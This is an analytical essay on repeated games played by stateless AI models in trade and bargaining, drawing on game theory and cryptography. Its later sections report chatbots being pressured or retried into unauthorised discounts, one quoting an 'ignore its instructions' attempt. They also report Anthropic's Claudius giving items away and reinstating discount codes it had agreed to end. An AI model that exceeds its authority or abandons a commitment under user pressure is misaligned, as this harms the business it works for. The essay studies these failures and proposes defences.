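Press and Dyson conclude that the player with the shortest memory sets the rules of the game, but a stateless model can't benefit from this because their strategies require a memory of one round. A player with that memory can set the other player's long-run average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever the other player does. It can also claim an unequal share, for example by using a strategy that keeps its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at three times the other player's. The other player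 then does best by always cooperating, which gives it an average of about 1.91, while the player using the strategy averages about 3.73.

A model with no memory cannot reward the record-keeper for cooperating. If the model cooperates with probability p and the record-keeper cooperates with frequency q, the record-keeper's average payoff is 1 + 4p − q(1 + p). This falls as q rises for every possible p, so the record-keeper has the same incentive to defect as in a single round.

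### What records can still reveal

Memory can still be useful. Press and Dyson note that a player with a long-memory strategy would have to play or simulate the game for some time to calculate the short-memory equivalent. The equivalent also depends on the other side's strategy, which the record-keeper may not know.

Suppose the supplier in the delegation game tosses a coin to decide whether its model will always honour deals or always cheat. A buyer without records does best by engaging every time, which earns an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 a round, or 50 in total at δ = 0.99. A buyer with records learns which model it faces by engaging once. After that, it earns 2 a round from an honest model and nothing from a cheat, because it declines to deal. That averages 1 a round after the first, so its expected total is 0.5 + 99 × 1 = 99.5. If the buyer knew from the start which model it faced, it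 could do just as well without records, by always engaging the honest model or never engaging the cheat. Zhu and Lin prove that when the opponent is drawn at random from several short-memory strategies, a best reply may need more than any fixed length of memory and is hard to compute.

Memory also matters when a player meets many opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolving populations with 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategies with long memories did better than many that perform well in two-player games.

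Uncertainty can even rescue cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof of mutual defection assumes that the buyer knows the model is stateless, but a buyer often cannot tell whether the supplier's software shows the model its order history. Suppose the model plays grim trigger with probability r, and otherwise has no memory and always cooperates. At δ = 0.99, paying in full every day earns the buyer 300 in either case. Inventing a complaint earns 104 in total if the model remembers and 500 if it doesn't. The buyer prefers to pay if

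300 ≥ 104r + 500(1 − r), or r ≥ 0.505.

For other discount factors, the condition is r ≥ 1/(2δ). A buyer who thinks the model is slightly more likely than not to keep records will therefore deal honestly with it and never find out whether it keeps them.

### A sender who cannot see the reply

*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies a repeated game in which a sender, such as a financial adviser, learns the current state of the world each round and sends a message to a receiver, such as a client, who then acts. The payoffs depend on the state and the action. In a version called the blind game, the sender never learns what the receiver did. Renault, Solan and Vieille proved that, when states are independent from round to round, every equilibrium payoff of the blind game is also an equilibrium payoff when the sender can see the receiver's actions. But some equilibrium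 payoffs of the game with sight cannot occur in any equilibrium of the blind game.

The sender's blindness adds no new equilibrium payoffs. In any equilibrium of the blind game, the receiver can switch to a strategy that depends only on the sender's messages and gives each action the same odds as before, which leaves the payoffs unchanged. If the sender could then see the actions, it would learn nothing useful, since they are random responses to messages it already knows, so it would have no new way to gain. The receiver would have none either, because the sender's strategy would still ignore the receiver's actions.

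In an example with two states and three actions, a patient sender and receiver can each average about 2 if the sender sees the receiver's past actions. This requires the receiver to often choose an action in one of the states that is not the best for itself. If the receiver switches to the more profitable action, a sender who sees this can stop giving useful information. When the sender cannot see the switch, the receiver makes it and averages about 2.5, and the arrangement collapses. Cooperation with a stateless model in the prisoner's dilemma likewise breaks down because the model cannot see past defections and respond to them.

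A blind sender still knows much more than a stateless model. It knows the current state, all earlier states, its own past messages and the round number. The receiver can check over many rounds whether "good" and "bad" reports come as often as good and bad states do, and the sender can keep its own count so that its reports pass the check. Renault and colleagues note that the blind game can therefore have equilibrium payoffs that no average of single-round equilibria provides. A stateless sender could report the current state truthfully if its prompt contained it, but could not adjust its report to balance earlier ones.

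The result that blinding adds no equilibrium payoffs does not carry over to stateless players in general. A blind player can count rounds and plan to cheat in a known last round, but a stateless model cannot tell when it has reached that round. Its lack of memory can therefore make possible a deal that would fail if it could count.

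## When a one-sided threat to punish works

In the delegation game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, only the supplier, here the model, needs a reason to stay honest. If the buyer plays grim trigger, ordering every day until the model first cheats and then never again, only the buyer needs to remember past rounds.

### What the first cheat costs

Let the model honour each deal with probability p. While the buyer keeps ordering, the model earns an average of 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p a round. Trade survives into the next round with probability p, so the model's expected total W satisfies

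W = (3 − p) + δpW, which gives W = (3 − p)/(1 − δp).

Multiplying this total by 1 − δ gives the average payoff per round:

V(p) = (1 − δ)(3 − p)/(1 − δp).

The slope of V has the same sign as 3δ − 1, whatever p is. If δ is above 1/3, increasing p raises the model's payoff, so always honouring is best, and if δ is below 1/3, always cheating is best. A cheat gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. Discounted, those losses total 2δ/(1 − δ), which equals 1 when δ = 1/3.

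At δ = 0.9, a relationship that nobody breaks off lasts ten rounds on average:

| Probability of honouring | Expected rounds of trade | Model's average payoff | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A model that honours nine deals in ten earns little more than half as much as one that honours them all.

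Memory would not help the supplier here. The supplier faces the same choice in every round while trade continues, so one with full records would also honour every deal when δ is above 1/3. Once trade has stopped, the supplier has nothing left to decide. The calculation assumes that all instances of the model change policy together, and a single instance choosing alone faces a different problem.

When δ is at least 1/3, the buyer's rule and the supplier's policy of always honouring form a Nash equilibrium. The supplier cannot gain by cheating, and the buyer already gets 2 a round, the most it can get in this game.

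### Would the buyer carry out the threat?

A Nash equilibrium does not require the buyer to be willing to carry out a threat that it never has to use. Suppose the buyer is certain that the model honours 99 percent of deals and sends the wrong grade by mistake in the other 1 percent. If the wrong grade arrives, the next order is still worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 1.97 to the buyer, while declining is worth 0. The buyer therefore treats the cheat as a mistake and orders again instead of punishing it.

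Two players with memory can avoid this problem. After cheating once, the supplier could switch to cheating in every later round, and the buyer's best reply would then be to decline. A stateless model cannot change its behaviour in response to an earlier round, so the buyer has no reason to stop buying unless the cheat changes what the buyer believes about the model's policy.

A buyer that is unsure of the policy can learn from a cheat. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model always cheats, and a 90 percent chance that it is honest with a 1 percent slip rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the always-cheating policy after one cheat is

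0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.1/0.109 ≈ 92 percent.

The next order now has an expected value of about −0.75, so the buyer stops. If the buyer's initial suspicion is only 0.1 percent, one cheat raises it to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9 percent. The next order then has an expected value of about 1.70, so the buyer continues. A second cheat in a row raises the suspicion to about 91 percent, and the buyer stops.

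These figures assume a buyer that looks only one order ahead. A buyer that expects to return has more to gain from another try, because it loses 1 once if cheated but gains nearly 2 a round from then on if the supplier is honest. At δ = 0.9, another try is worthwhile whenever the chance that the policy is honest exceeds about 5 percent. This buyer stops after two cheats if its initial suspicion was 10 percent, and after three if it was 0.1 percent. Even then, a model that always cheats earns only 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 from three cheats, compared with 20 for always honouring.

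Whether the threat is believable also depends on which policies the buyer considers possible. One honoured deal proves that the model does not always cheat, so a buyer that considered only the two policies above would excuse every later cheat as a slip. A model that honoured half its deals could exploit that buyer. A more careful buyer would use its log to estimate p, the share of deals the model honours. But it would still gain on average from ordering whenever 3p − 1 is above 0, or p is above 1/3. Inference therefore makes the threat believable against policies that honour less than a third of deals, but gives the buyer no reason to leave a supplier that honours 40 percent.

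### When the model may have changed

Buyers have good reason to be unsure how a supplier's model will behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also shifted between versions from the same company, falling from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. These models saw past rounds, so the rates don't measure how stateless models would play. But they suggest that a supplier could greatly change its model's behavior by installing an upgrade, without telling the buyer or meaning to cheat.

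It is harder to punish a player forever if that player may have been replaced without notice. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the theory, describe a firm whose customers can see how much effort it makes even while they are punishing it. If the firm may have changed owners without their knowledge, one round of high effort during the punishment persuades them that an honest owner has taken over. They return at once, so the punishment no longer works as a deterrent.

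The packaging buyer would take longer to return, because it sees no deliveries while it is not ordering. Suppose the buyer is certain today that the model always cheats. The supplier has a 1 percent chance of replacing the model each day, and nine in ten replacements are honest, with the usual 1 percent slip rate. A buyer looking one order ahead will try again after 47 days, when the chance of an honoured deal first exceeds 1/3. At δ = 0.99, the supplier loses about 75 by missing 47 days of honest trade, far more than the 1 it gained by cheating.

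### When the buyer knows the policy first

So far, the buyer has had to infer the supplier's policy. Suppose instead that the supplier fixes its policy first and the buyer can verify it before trading. The buyer then orders whenever p is above 1/3. The supplier earns 3 − p a round, so it sets p just above 1/3 and gets about 2.67 instead of 2, while the buyer gets almost nothing. This 2.67 is the supplier's commitment payoff, the most it can earn when its strategy is fixed and known first and the buyer chooses its best response.

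With this timing, the buyer needs neither a threat nor records. But if the supplier could secretly replace the policy after the buyer checked it, always cheating would earn the supplier 3 a round for as long as the buyer kept ordering. The commitment payoff therefore depends on the buyer knowing which policy the model actually runs.

A model's announced commitment may not reveal how it will play. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models made commitments and then played ten-round games. Averaged over the rounds, Llama broke its commitments 98.6 percent of the time in the El Farol game and 10.1 percent of the time in a tragedy-of-the-commons game. In a public goods game, GPT broke its commitments 97 percent of the time in the first round and 5 percent of the time in the last. A counterpart that relied on these commitments would often have predicted the wrong move.

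Learning a supplier's policy from a log is more reliable but slow. A buyer needs about 2,200 orders to distinguish, at two standard errors, a policy that honours 34 percent of deals from one that honours 32 percent. A supplier that wants buyers to recognise its policy sooner must honour deals more often, which reduces its payoff.

The buyer could also inspect the model before trading. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other and learn what the other will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, where simulation reveals only the odds of each move.

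In the main example, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each side gains 20, and if it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice profits from lending, on average, if the robot cooperates more than 100/120, or about 83 percent, of the time. She can learn this rate by paying 2. Bob knows that once she has paid, she will lend to any robot above the threshold, so he lowers the rate until it only just passes. Inspection then earns Alice too little to cover its cost, so she doesn't inspect. Without inspection, Bob's best choice is a robot that always defects, so Alice doesn't lend.

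Likewise, the packaging supplier's policy of just above 1/3 leaves the buyer almost no profit to pay for an inspection, so the supplier can expect 2.67 only if learning the policy costs the buyer almost nothing.

Kovařík and colleagues found a partial remedy. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, gaining 10 if it cooperates and losing 25 if it defects, and the robot cannot tell which level of trust she chose. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88 percent of the time. Bob earns more from her full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot cooperating that often, and Alice makes a profit at that rate. If the cost of inspection is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which both gain. A buyer could create a similar incentive by keeping the option of placing a small trial order instead of a full one.

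### When only the moves are visible

In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) studied a player that stays for the whole game and meets a series of opponents who each play once but know the history. In one example, the long-run player earns 4 from one move and 2 from another if the opponent cooperates. Each opponent will cooperate only if the probability of the less profitable move is between 50 and about 99 percent. If opponents can see these probabilities, a sufficiently patient long-run player can average 3 by using each move half the time. If they see only the moves, it can't average more than 2 in equilibrium, however patient it is.

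The limit exists because the player can choose again in every round. It will use the less profitable move only if the more profitable one brings a later punishment that cancels the extra gain. Its average then cannot exceed what the less profitable move earns. In the delegation game, the buyer orders only if the probability of honouring is at least 1/3. Honouring earns 2, so the limit is 2 by the same argument.

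Suppose the supplier can choose afresh each day and the buyer punishes mildly. After every cheat, the buyer skips one order with probability 1/(2δ), which is 0.56 at δ = 0.9. The supplier loses 2 from a skipped order, but only in the next round, so its expected loss is δ × 1/(2δ) × 2 = 1, which cancels the gain from cheating. The supplier averages 2 whether it honours or cheats, so it is willing to honour one deal in three. At that rate, the buyer averages 0 whatever it does, so it is willing to carry out the punishment.

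The limit does not constrain a stateless policy in the same way, because a stateless model cannot save its cheating for the rounds in which it is safe. Suppose δ is about 0.911 and the buyer stops for good only after ten cheats in a row. The best stateless policy is then to honour each deal with probability one third, which earns the model, as supplier, about 2.59 a round. The buyer averages 0 against this policy, so it has no reason to change its rule. A supplier with memory would break this equilibrium by cheating nine times, honouring the tenth deal and starting again, for an average close to 3. Having no memory therefore makes a more profitable equilibrium possible for the supplier, even though the buyer never sees the probability it uses.

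Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the limit also disappears for players with memory if the long-run player weights all rounds equally instead of discounting later ones. They also noted that slight uncertainty among opponents about the player can have a similar effect. If opponents think the player in the example might always use the two moves equally often, its payoff approaches 3 as δ approaches 1.

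### Reputation

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, suppose that opponents think there is some chance, however small, that a player always makes the one move it would most like to commit to. An ordinary player can then imitate that type. When both sides move at the same time, the ordinary player's payoff in every equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the payoff from committing to that move as its discount factor δ approaches 1.

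Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the proof with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a customised or a standard product. Customers prefer the customised product if they think the probability of high effort is above 1/2. The firm earns 2 from high effort with a customised product and 0 from high effort with a standard one. Suppose customers initially see a 1 percent chance that the firm is a type that always makes high effort. Each time they see high effort after giving it a probability of at most 1/2, their probability for this type at least doubles. After six such surprises, it is at least 64 percent, and customers buy the customised product from then on. Even if all six surprises come at the start, the firm averages at least 2 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

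In most of these models, the committed types choose actions with the same probabilities in every round, as a stateless policy does. Mailath and Samuelson note that when opponents play only once, more complicated types would not raise the guaranteed payoff. Against such opponents, memory therefore does not increase the benefit of being mistaken for a committed player.

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends the result to commitments that involve chance. In most games where the observed outcomes reveal the player's odds, the player's equilibrium payoff approaches the full commitment payoff as δ approaches 1. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, questions whether players who commit to fixed odds are plausible, since it is unclear what reasonable aims would lead anyone to use the same odds forever. A stateless model with a random-number tool doesn't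 need such aims, because its instructions can set the odds.

In the delegation game, however, the buyer may never collect the evidence. Mailath and Samuelson describe a similar purchase game in which a customer who declines to buy does not learn what the seller would have done. Even if customers think the seller may be committed to honesty, there is an equilibrium in which nobody buys, so the seller cannot build a reputation and earns 0.

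A buyer that can return needs less confidence in a new supplier than a one-time customer does. Suppose the supplier's model either always honours the deal or always cheats. A one-time customer buys only if the chance of honesty is above 1/3. A buyer that can return after a good delivery should place a first order if the chance is above (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), which is 4.8 percent at δ = 0.9. If the model cheats, the buyer loses 1 and leaves. Records therefore help an honest supplier win its first order, as well as deterring later cheating.

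A long-lived opponent may not make its best reply if it fears being punished for it. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, player 1 would earn 10 a round if player 2 always made its best reply. But player 2 is in a routine where it makes that reply only every other round, and it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that player 1 will punish it for leaving the routine. Player 2 stays because staying earns it almost 9.5 a round on average, while leaving would earn it at most 9.1. Depending on the payoffs, player 1's average can fall close to 1. A buyer that knows its supplier's model is stateless doesn't have this fear, because the model cannot punish any move. Doubt about whether the model has a memory can therefore stop the other player from making its best reply, although the same doubt could support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

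### Sellers that are all tempted

Pei replaces committed types with sellers who are all tempted to cheat, though by different amounts. When only one level of temptation is possible, the trust game in *Trust and Betrayals* is the delegation game in different units. Its commitment payoff converts to 2.67 and its equilibrium limit to 2. If buyers are unsure how much honest service costs the seller, a patient seller can earn more than 2, unless its cost is the lowest that buyers consider possible. Honouring costs the packaging supplier 1. If buyers think the cost might be as low as 0.5, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.35 under Pei's result.

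In the best equilibrium for the seller, the seller builds up a good record, uses some of it up by cheating and may then rebuild it. No type of seller keeps randomising between honest service and cheating after every history. A stateless policy cannot follow this strategy because it requires the seller to know its own record.

Short records can be enough to encourage honesty. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) considers buyers who see only how often the seller took each action in the last K rounds. Pei proves that in some games a patient seller can secure approximately its commitment payoff by serving honestly every time, even if K is 1. The theorem requires that honest service reduce the seller's payoff by less when the buyer trusts the seller than when it doesn't. The delegation game does not meet this condition, since honouring reduces the seller's payoff by 1 if the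 buyer orders and by nothing if it doesn't.

Longer records can even weaken the threat. Suppose buyers expect the seller to cheat once every K rounds, but don't know the round number. A buyer who sees one cheat in the last K rounds thinks the chance of another today is about 1/K. If K is large, the buyer has no reason to punish the seller, who can safely keep cheating at that rate. A stateless model cannot follow this schedule because it cannot count rounds, but a buyer who attributes an occasional cheat to a 1 percent slip rate forgives it for much the same reason.

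### Chicken: when being unable to adapt helps

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose the supplier and the buyer must settle each morning who pays for delivery. Each can insist that the other pays or yield, and if both insist, the order falls through. The payoffs, with the model's first, are:

| | Buyer yields | Buyer insists |
|---|---|---|
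| **Model yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Model insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The single-round game has two equilibria without randomness, and in each, one side insists while the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each side insists with probability 1/2 and receives an average payoff of 2.

A supplier can profit from its model's inability to adapt. If the model always insists and the buyer knows this, the buyer gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it yields every day and the model earns 4. Against a supplier with a memory, the buyer might insist for a week to teach it to yield. Against a stateless model, the buyer would lose 1 a day without changing the model's behavior.

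The supplier's managers may still change the model's instructions if they notice that orders keep falling through. At δ = 0.99, a buyer who was sure they would do so could insist for up to 137 days and still gain overall, because it would earn 4 a day afterward instead of 1. The supplier's advantage is therefore secure only if the buyer believes that the managers won't give way either.

Only one side can have this advantage at a time. Each side's commitment payoff is 4, but no outcome gives both sides 4. If the buyer also uses a stateless model that always insists, every order falls through and both sides earn 0. Neither model can learn from the failed orders, however many there are.

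How often a supplier's model should insist depends on how often it meets copies of itself. Suppose a share x of its counterparts run the same stateless policy, the rest are record-keepers that know the policy, and the model cannot tell them apart. If the policy insists with probability s, two copies that meet each earn 3 − s − 2s² on average, which is highest when s = 0. Record-keepers yield only if s is above 1/2, and the model then earns an average of 3 + s against them. If x is below 1/6, the model should always insist. As x rises from 1/6 to 1/4, the best s falls from 1 to 1/2. For x between 1/4 and 5/7, the model should insist just over half the time, and above 5/7 it should always yield.

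## How far a stateless policy can be exploited

A stateless model's inability to adapt helps it in chicken but lowers its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. We can measure the loss against the model's security level, the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. In this game the security level is 1 a round, which the model can guarantee by always defecting. If it cooperates with probability p against a record-keeper that defects, it averages only 1 − p a round, while the record-keeper averages 1 + 4p.

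When the model cooperates 10 percentage points more often, its payoff falls by 0.1 a round and the record-keeper's rises by 0.4. At δ = 0.99, the model loses 10 and the record-keeper gains 40 over the whole game.

A player with memory can stop cooperating once the other side defects. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other side's first defection and defects in every round after it. It gets 0 in the round of that first defection and at least 1 in every later round, so its total shortfall from the security level is at most 1, however long the game lasts. A stateless model that always cooperates can't respond to defection, so it falls short by 1 each time the record-keeper defects, or by 100 if the record-keeper defects in all 100 rounds.

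There is no such risk in the delegation game. The buyer can always stay away, so the model's security level is 0, and no policy earns less than that.

Haggling over prices is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. If the packaging supplier's model takes £50 off an order that the buyer would have placed anyway, the supplier loses £50 and the buyer gains it. A stateless model that grants half of all discount requests does so at the same rate for a buyer who asks every day as for one who asks once a year.

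### How a buyer learns the policy

In the prisoner's dilemma, the record-keeper defects however often the model cooperates, but a haggling buyer may need to know how often the model concedes. Suppose each request for a discount costs the buyer 1 in staff time and a successful one saves 3. Haggling pays only if the model concedes more than a third of the time. If the buyer's log shows concessions in 42 percent of attempts, it must be long enough to rule out a true rate of one third before the buyer can be confident that haggling pays.

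Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from the true rate. After n attempts, the probability that the observed rate is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The gap here is t = 0.42 − 1/3 ≈ 0.0867. Setting the bound to 5 percent gives

n = ln(40)/(2t²) ≈ 246.

At one order a day, that is about a year of working days. If the log showed concessions in only 10 percent of attempts, 34 attempts would be enough, because 10 percent is much further from one third than 42 percent is. A buyer may instead want to fix a rule in advance that is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, whether the true rate is 42 percent or one third. The cut-off should then be halfway between the two rates, and the same kind of bound gives about 800 attempts. All these figures assume that the policy stays the same. If the supplier changes the model or its instructions,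 the buyer has to start counting again.

Buyers can shorten the year by pooling their logs. All instances follow the same policy, so each customer's attempts are evidence for every other customer, and ten buyers with 25 attempts each together have enough. Shoppers already share such evidence about Nibble, a chatbot that negotiates prices for online shops. The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) describes how George McGowan, a software engineer, got Nibble to lower the price of a mattress from £940 to £870. Fortune (2024) reported that other users then compared the discounts they could get, and one reached £862. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* covers a video, viewed over 41,000 times, in which a shopper talks about haggling with Nibble at the fashion retailer Oh Polly. One commenter had just got a dress down from £150 to £98.

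Pooling knowledge among shoppers also weakens a seller that keeps a file on each customer, because the shopper who copies a trick from a video may be a first-time customer with an empty file.

If the buyer knows or guesses which model the supplier uses, it can also query that model outside the game. With its own account at the provider, it can run 246 trial negotiations in an afternoon without the supplier seeing them. The buyer has to guess the supplier's instructions, so the model may behave differently in the trials than in the real game. The trials are most useful for finding a few promising arguments to test on the supplier itself.

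### Habits worth recording

A bargaining policy is more complicated than a single probability, and a record-keeper can look for patterns in it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models negotiated consumer purchases with each other. Buyers' agents with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, without trying for a better one.

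A seller that keeps records can quickly exploit a stateless buyer. Suppose an agent has a budget between £500 and £1,000 for a daily purchase and accepts any price up to that budget. The seller offers £750 on the first day. If the agent accepts, the seller tries £875 the next day, and if it refuses, £625. Each offer halves the range, so six offers locate the budget to within £8. A buyer with a memory could mislead the seller by refusing some affordable prices in the hope of better ones later. A stateless agent can't do this selectively, but its firm can protect it by setting a lower limit, such as the price at which a rival supplier would sell. The seller's search then finds that limit instead of the most the firm could pay.

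A model's opening offers are another habit that a counterpart with records can learn. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models from the GPT and Gemini series bargained over a camera. Higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. One buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480 before agreeing. A seller who has seen this once knows that this model may return to a higher offer after lowering it.

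*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best sellers started far above their costs and came down gradually. Buyers that made quick, uniform concessions immediately revealed how much they were willing to pay. Models in these negotiations could see the earlier offers, so forgetting did not cause their mistakes. Forgetting matters when the two sides negotiate again the next day, because the seller can use what it learned about the buyer's limit, while the buyer's agent has no record of the first negotiation and opens the same way again.

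A record-keeper can even use its past games to train an opponent for the stateless model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer by rewarding it for good deals. Against a seller told to act desperate and beg for a quick sale, the buyer earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. It took about 70 percent of the available gains in the deals it closed. Other leading models closed more deals but on much worse terms. The trained buyer doesn't need a log during a negotiation because its weights already reflect what it learned from earlier ones.

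### A fresh try after every refusal

So far, one attempt has counted as one round. In bargaining, a refusal often costs the buyer only the time it takes to open a new conversation, in which the model cannot see that it has just said no. Suppose the supplier's model grants a very large discount in 2 percent of conversations. The probability that a buyer gets it at least once in 100 tries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

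If the model concedes in an average of one in 50 conversations, a buyer's chance of getting at least one concession passes 50 percent at the 35th try and 99 percent at the 228th. A buyer who can retry freely can therefore expect to get a concession eventually, even though the supplier may think the policy strict because the average is low. To keep the chance of any concession in 100 tries below 5 percent, the model would have to concede in fewer than about one in 1,950 conversations.

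A buyer can exploit ordinary variation in the same way. If the discount the model offers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 percent, a buyer who asks once gets 10 percent on average. The best of four offers averages 16 percent, and the best of nine averages 18. Another try is worth making as long as its expected gain exceeds its cost, so a 2 percent chance of saving £500 justifies any try that costs less than £10.

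Retrying works because the buyer keeps the good answers and discards the rest. The seller would lose less if it could disown a concession afterwards, but it can't always do so. Fortune mentions that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour an unauthorised discount that its chatbot had offered. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot had no authority to grant discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer one and then to raise it repeatedly, up to 80 percent. The customer used the code on an order worth thousands of pounds, and the order was cancelled.

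That customer kept pressing within one conversation instead of starting new ones. If the software included the earlier conversation with each new message, as is usual, the chatbot had every earlier concession in its input and still made another. A record of past rounds helps only if the policy uses it to become firmer.

### The same answer to the same question

A simple remedy for retries is to give each input a fixed answer, so that sending the same request a hundred times counts as one try. The deploying firm can store the model's first reply to a message and reuse it whenever the same message arrives, or run the model without randomness.

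Buyers can reword their requests, however. Suppose that 2 percent of wordings get the discount and that the answer to each wording never changes. A buyer needs to try 50 wordings on average to find one that works, and can then reuse it every day. Getting the discount on 200 orders takes an average of 50 + 199 = 249 messages. If the model drew its answer at random each time, it would take about 200 × 50 = 10,000. Fixing the answers reduces the number of messages needed by a factor of about forty, and the successful wording will work for other buyers too.

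Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2020), in *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory*, study turn-based games where a player without memory always makes the same move in what looks to it like the same position. Its opponent sees everything but doesn't know the player's rule at first. In one of their games, the memoryless player has an "exit" move that loses the game for it during an opening stage and wins it afterwards. The opponent therefore uses the opening to find moves that don't provoke an exit, and then repeats only those. If the opponent can force a win at all, it can do so in a number of rounds that grows no faster than the square of the number of positions. Deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of computer memory. Planning which moves to test may therefore be very difficult in a complicated game, although repeating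 the successful ones takes no calculation.

A better remedy is to base the decision on the facts of the case, however the request is worded. The supplier's software can feed the customer's identity, the product and the date into a pseudorandom function, a calculation with a secret key whose results look random to anyone without the key. If the result falls in the lowest 2 percent of its range, the software instructs the model to offer the discount, and otherwise to refuse. A buyer who sends 100 versions of the request on one day gets the same decision each time. Over 200 orders, the buyer can expect the discount about four times, as the supplier intended. The software stores nothing about past requests because it can recalculate each decision. The method fails if buyers can easily open new accounts or get the model to ignore the software's decision.

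### Resettable devices

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with devices that cannot reliably retain memory. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) studied the case where the verifier can return the prover to its starting state as often as it likes and make it reuse the same random numbers. All previously known zero-knowledge proofs were easy to break in this setting, and the paper introduced new ones that remain secure.

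Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues (2001), in *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks*, give an example in which a smart card proves its identity. The card holds a secret number s, and everyone knows its square, calculated modulo a large number N, meaning that only the remainder after division by N is kept. The proof has three steps:

1. The card picks a random number r and sends its square.
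2. The verifier asks for either r or r × s.
3. The card sends the number requested, and the verifier checks its square.

Either answer alone looks random and reveals nothing about s. But someone who has captured the card can ask for r, disconnect the battery to reset the card, and then ask for r × s with the same r. After the reset, the card has no record of its first answer, so it gives the second, although it should never give both for the same r. With N = 77, s = 10 and r = 3, the answers are 3 and 30, and dividing 30 by 3 gives the secret, 10.

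In one of Bellare and colleagues' remedies, the verifier must first commit to its question in a sealed form that it cannot change, and the card uses a pseudorandom function to calculate r from that commitment. If an attacker resets the card and commits to the other question, the card produces an unrelated r, and the attacker can no longer combine the two answers. For identification in which the card signs documents chosen by the verifier, they recommend signatures that use no randomness or stored state.

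The supplier's keyed discount works on the same principle, since it makes the random draw depend on the request in a way the buyer can't manipulate. But the cryptographic guarantee doesn't carry over to bargaining, because a quotation has to reveal a price, while the answers in a zero-knowledge proof are designed to reveal nothing useful. A buyer who collects enough quotations will learn the supplier's pricing policy, however well the software handles repeated requests.

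### Price floors

A seller can limit its losses without hiding its policy. Digital Commerce 360 reported that the retailer Industry West set a maximum discount for the chatbot Nibble, which was more than 20 percent for some products. If the software enforces that limit and the model cannot change it, a buyer cannot get a larger discount, however many times they try. McGowan had first told Nibble to ignore its instructions and sell him the mattress for £500, and it refused.

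The floor raises the seller's security level. If the floor is above cost, the seller makes a profit on each sale, even to the most persistent buyer. But persistent buyers will pay close to the floor, as the best-of-nine calculation shows, and if they share their methods, other buyers will too. A seller with a stateless model should therefore choose a floor at which it would be content to sell to everyone. Industry West applied a related rule when it switched the chatbot off during a Memorial Day sale because the sale price was already the lowest it would offer.

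### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic documented a similar problem in Project Vend, an experiment with the safety company Andon Labs in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, employees persuaded the shopkeeper, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius, to give them numerous discount codes. Claudius let other customers reduce their prices afterwards because of those codes, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee questioned its 25 percent staff discount, given that 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

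Claudius was not stateless, because it had tools for keeping notes. It needed them because the shop's full history would not have fitted into a prompt. Its record was therefore partial, and it had to write and consult the notes itself. It had no system for tracking its dealings with each customer. Anthropic called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase, but it also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests, so poor memory alone can't explain the losses.

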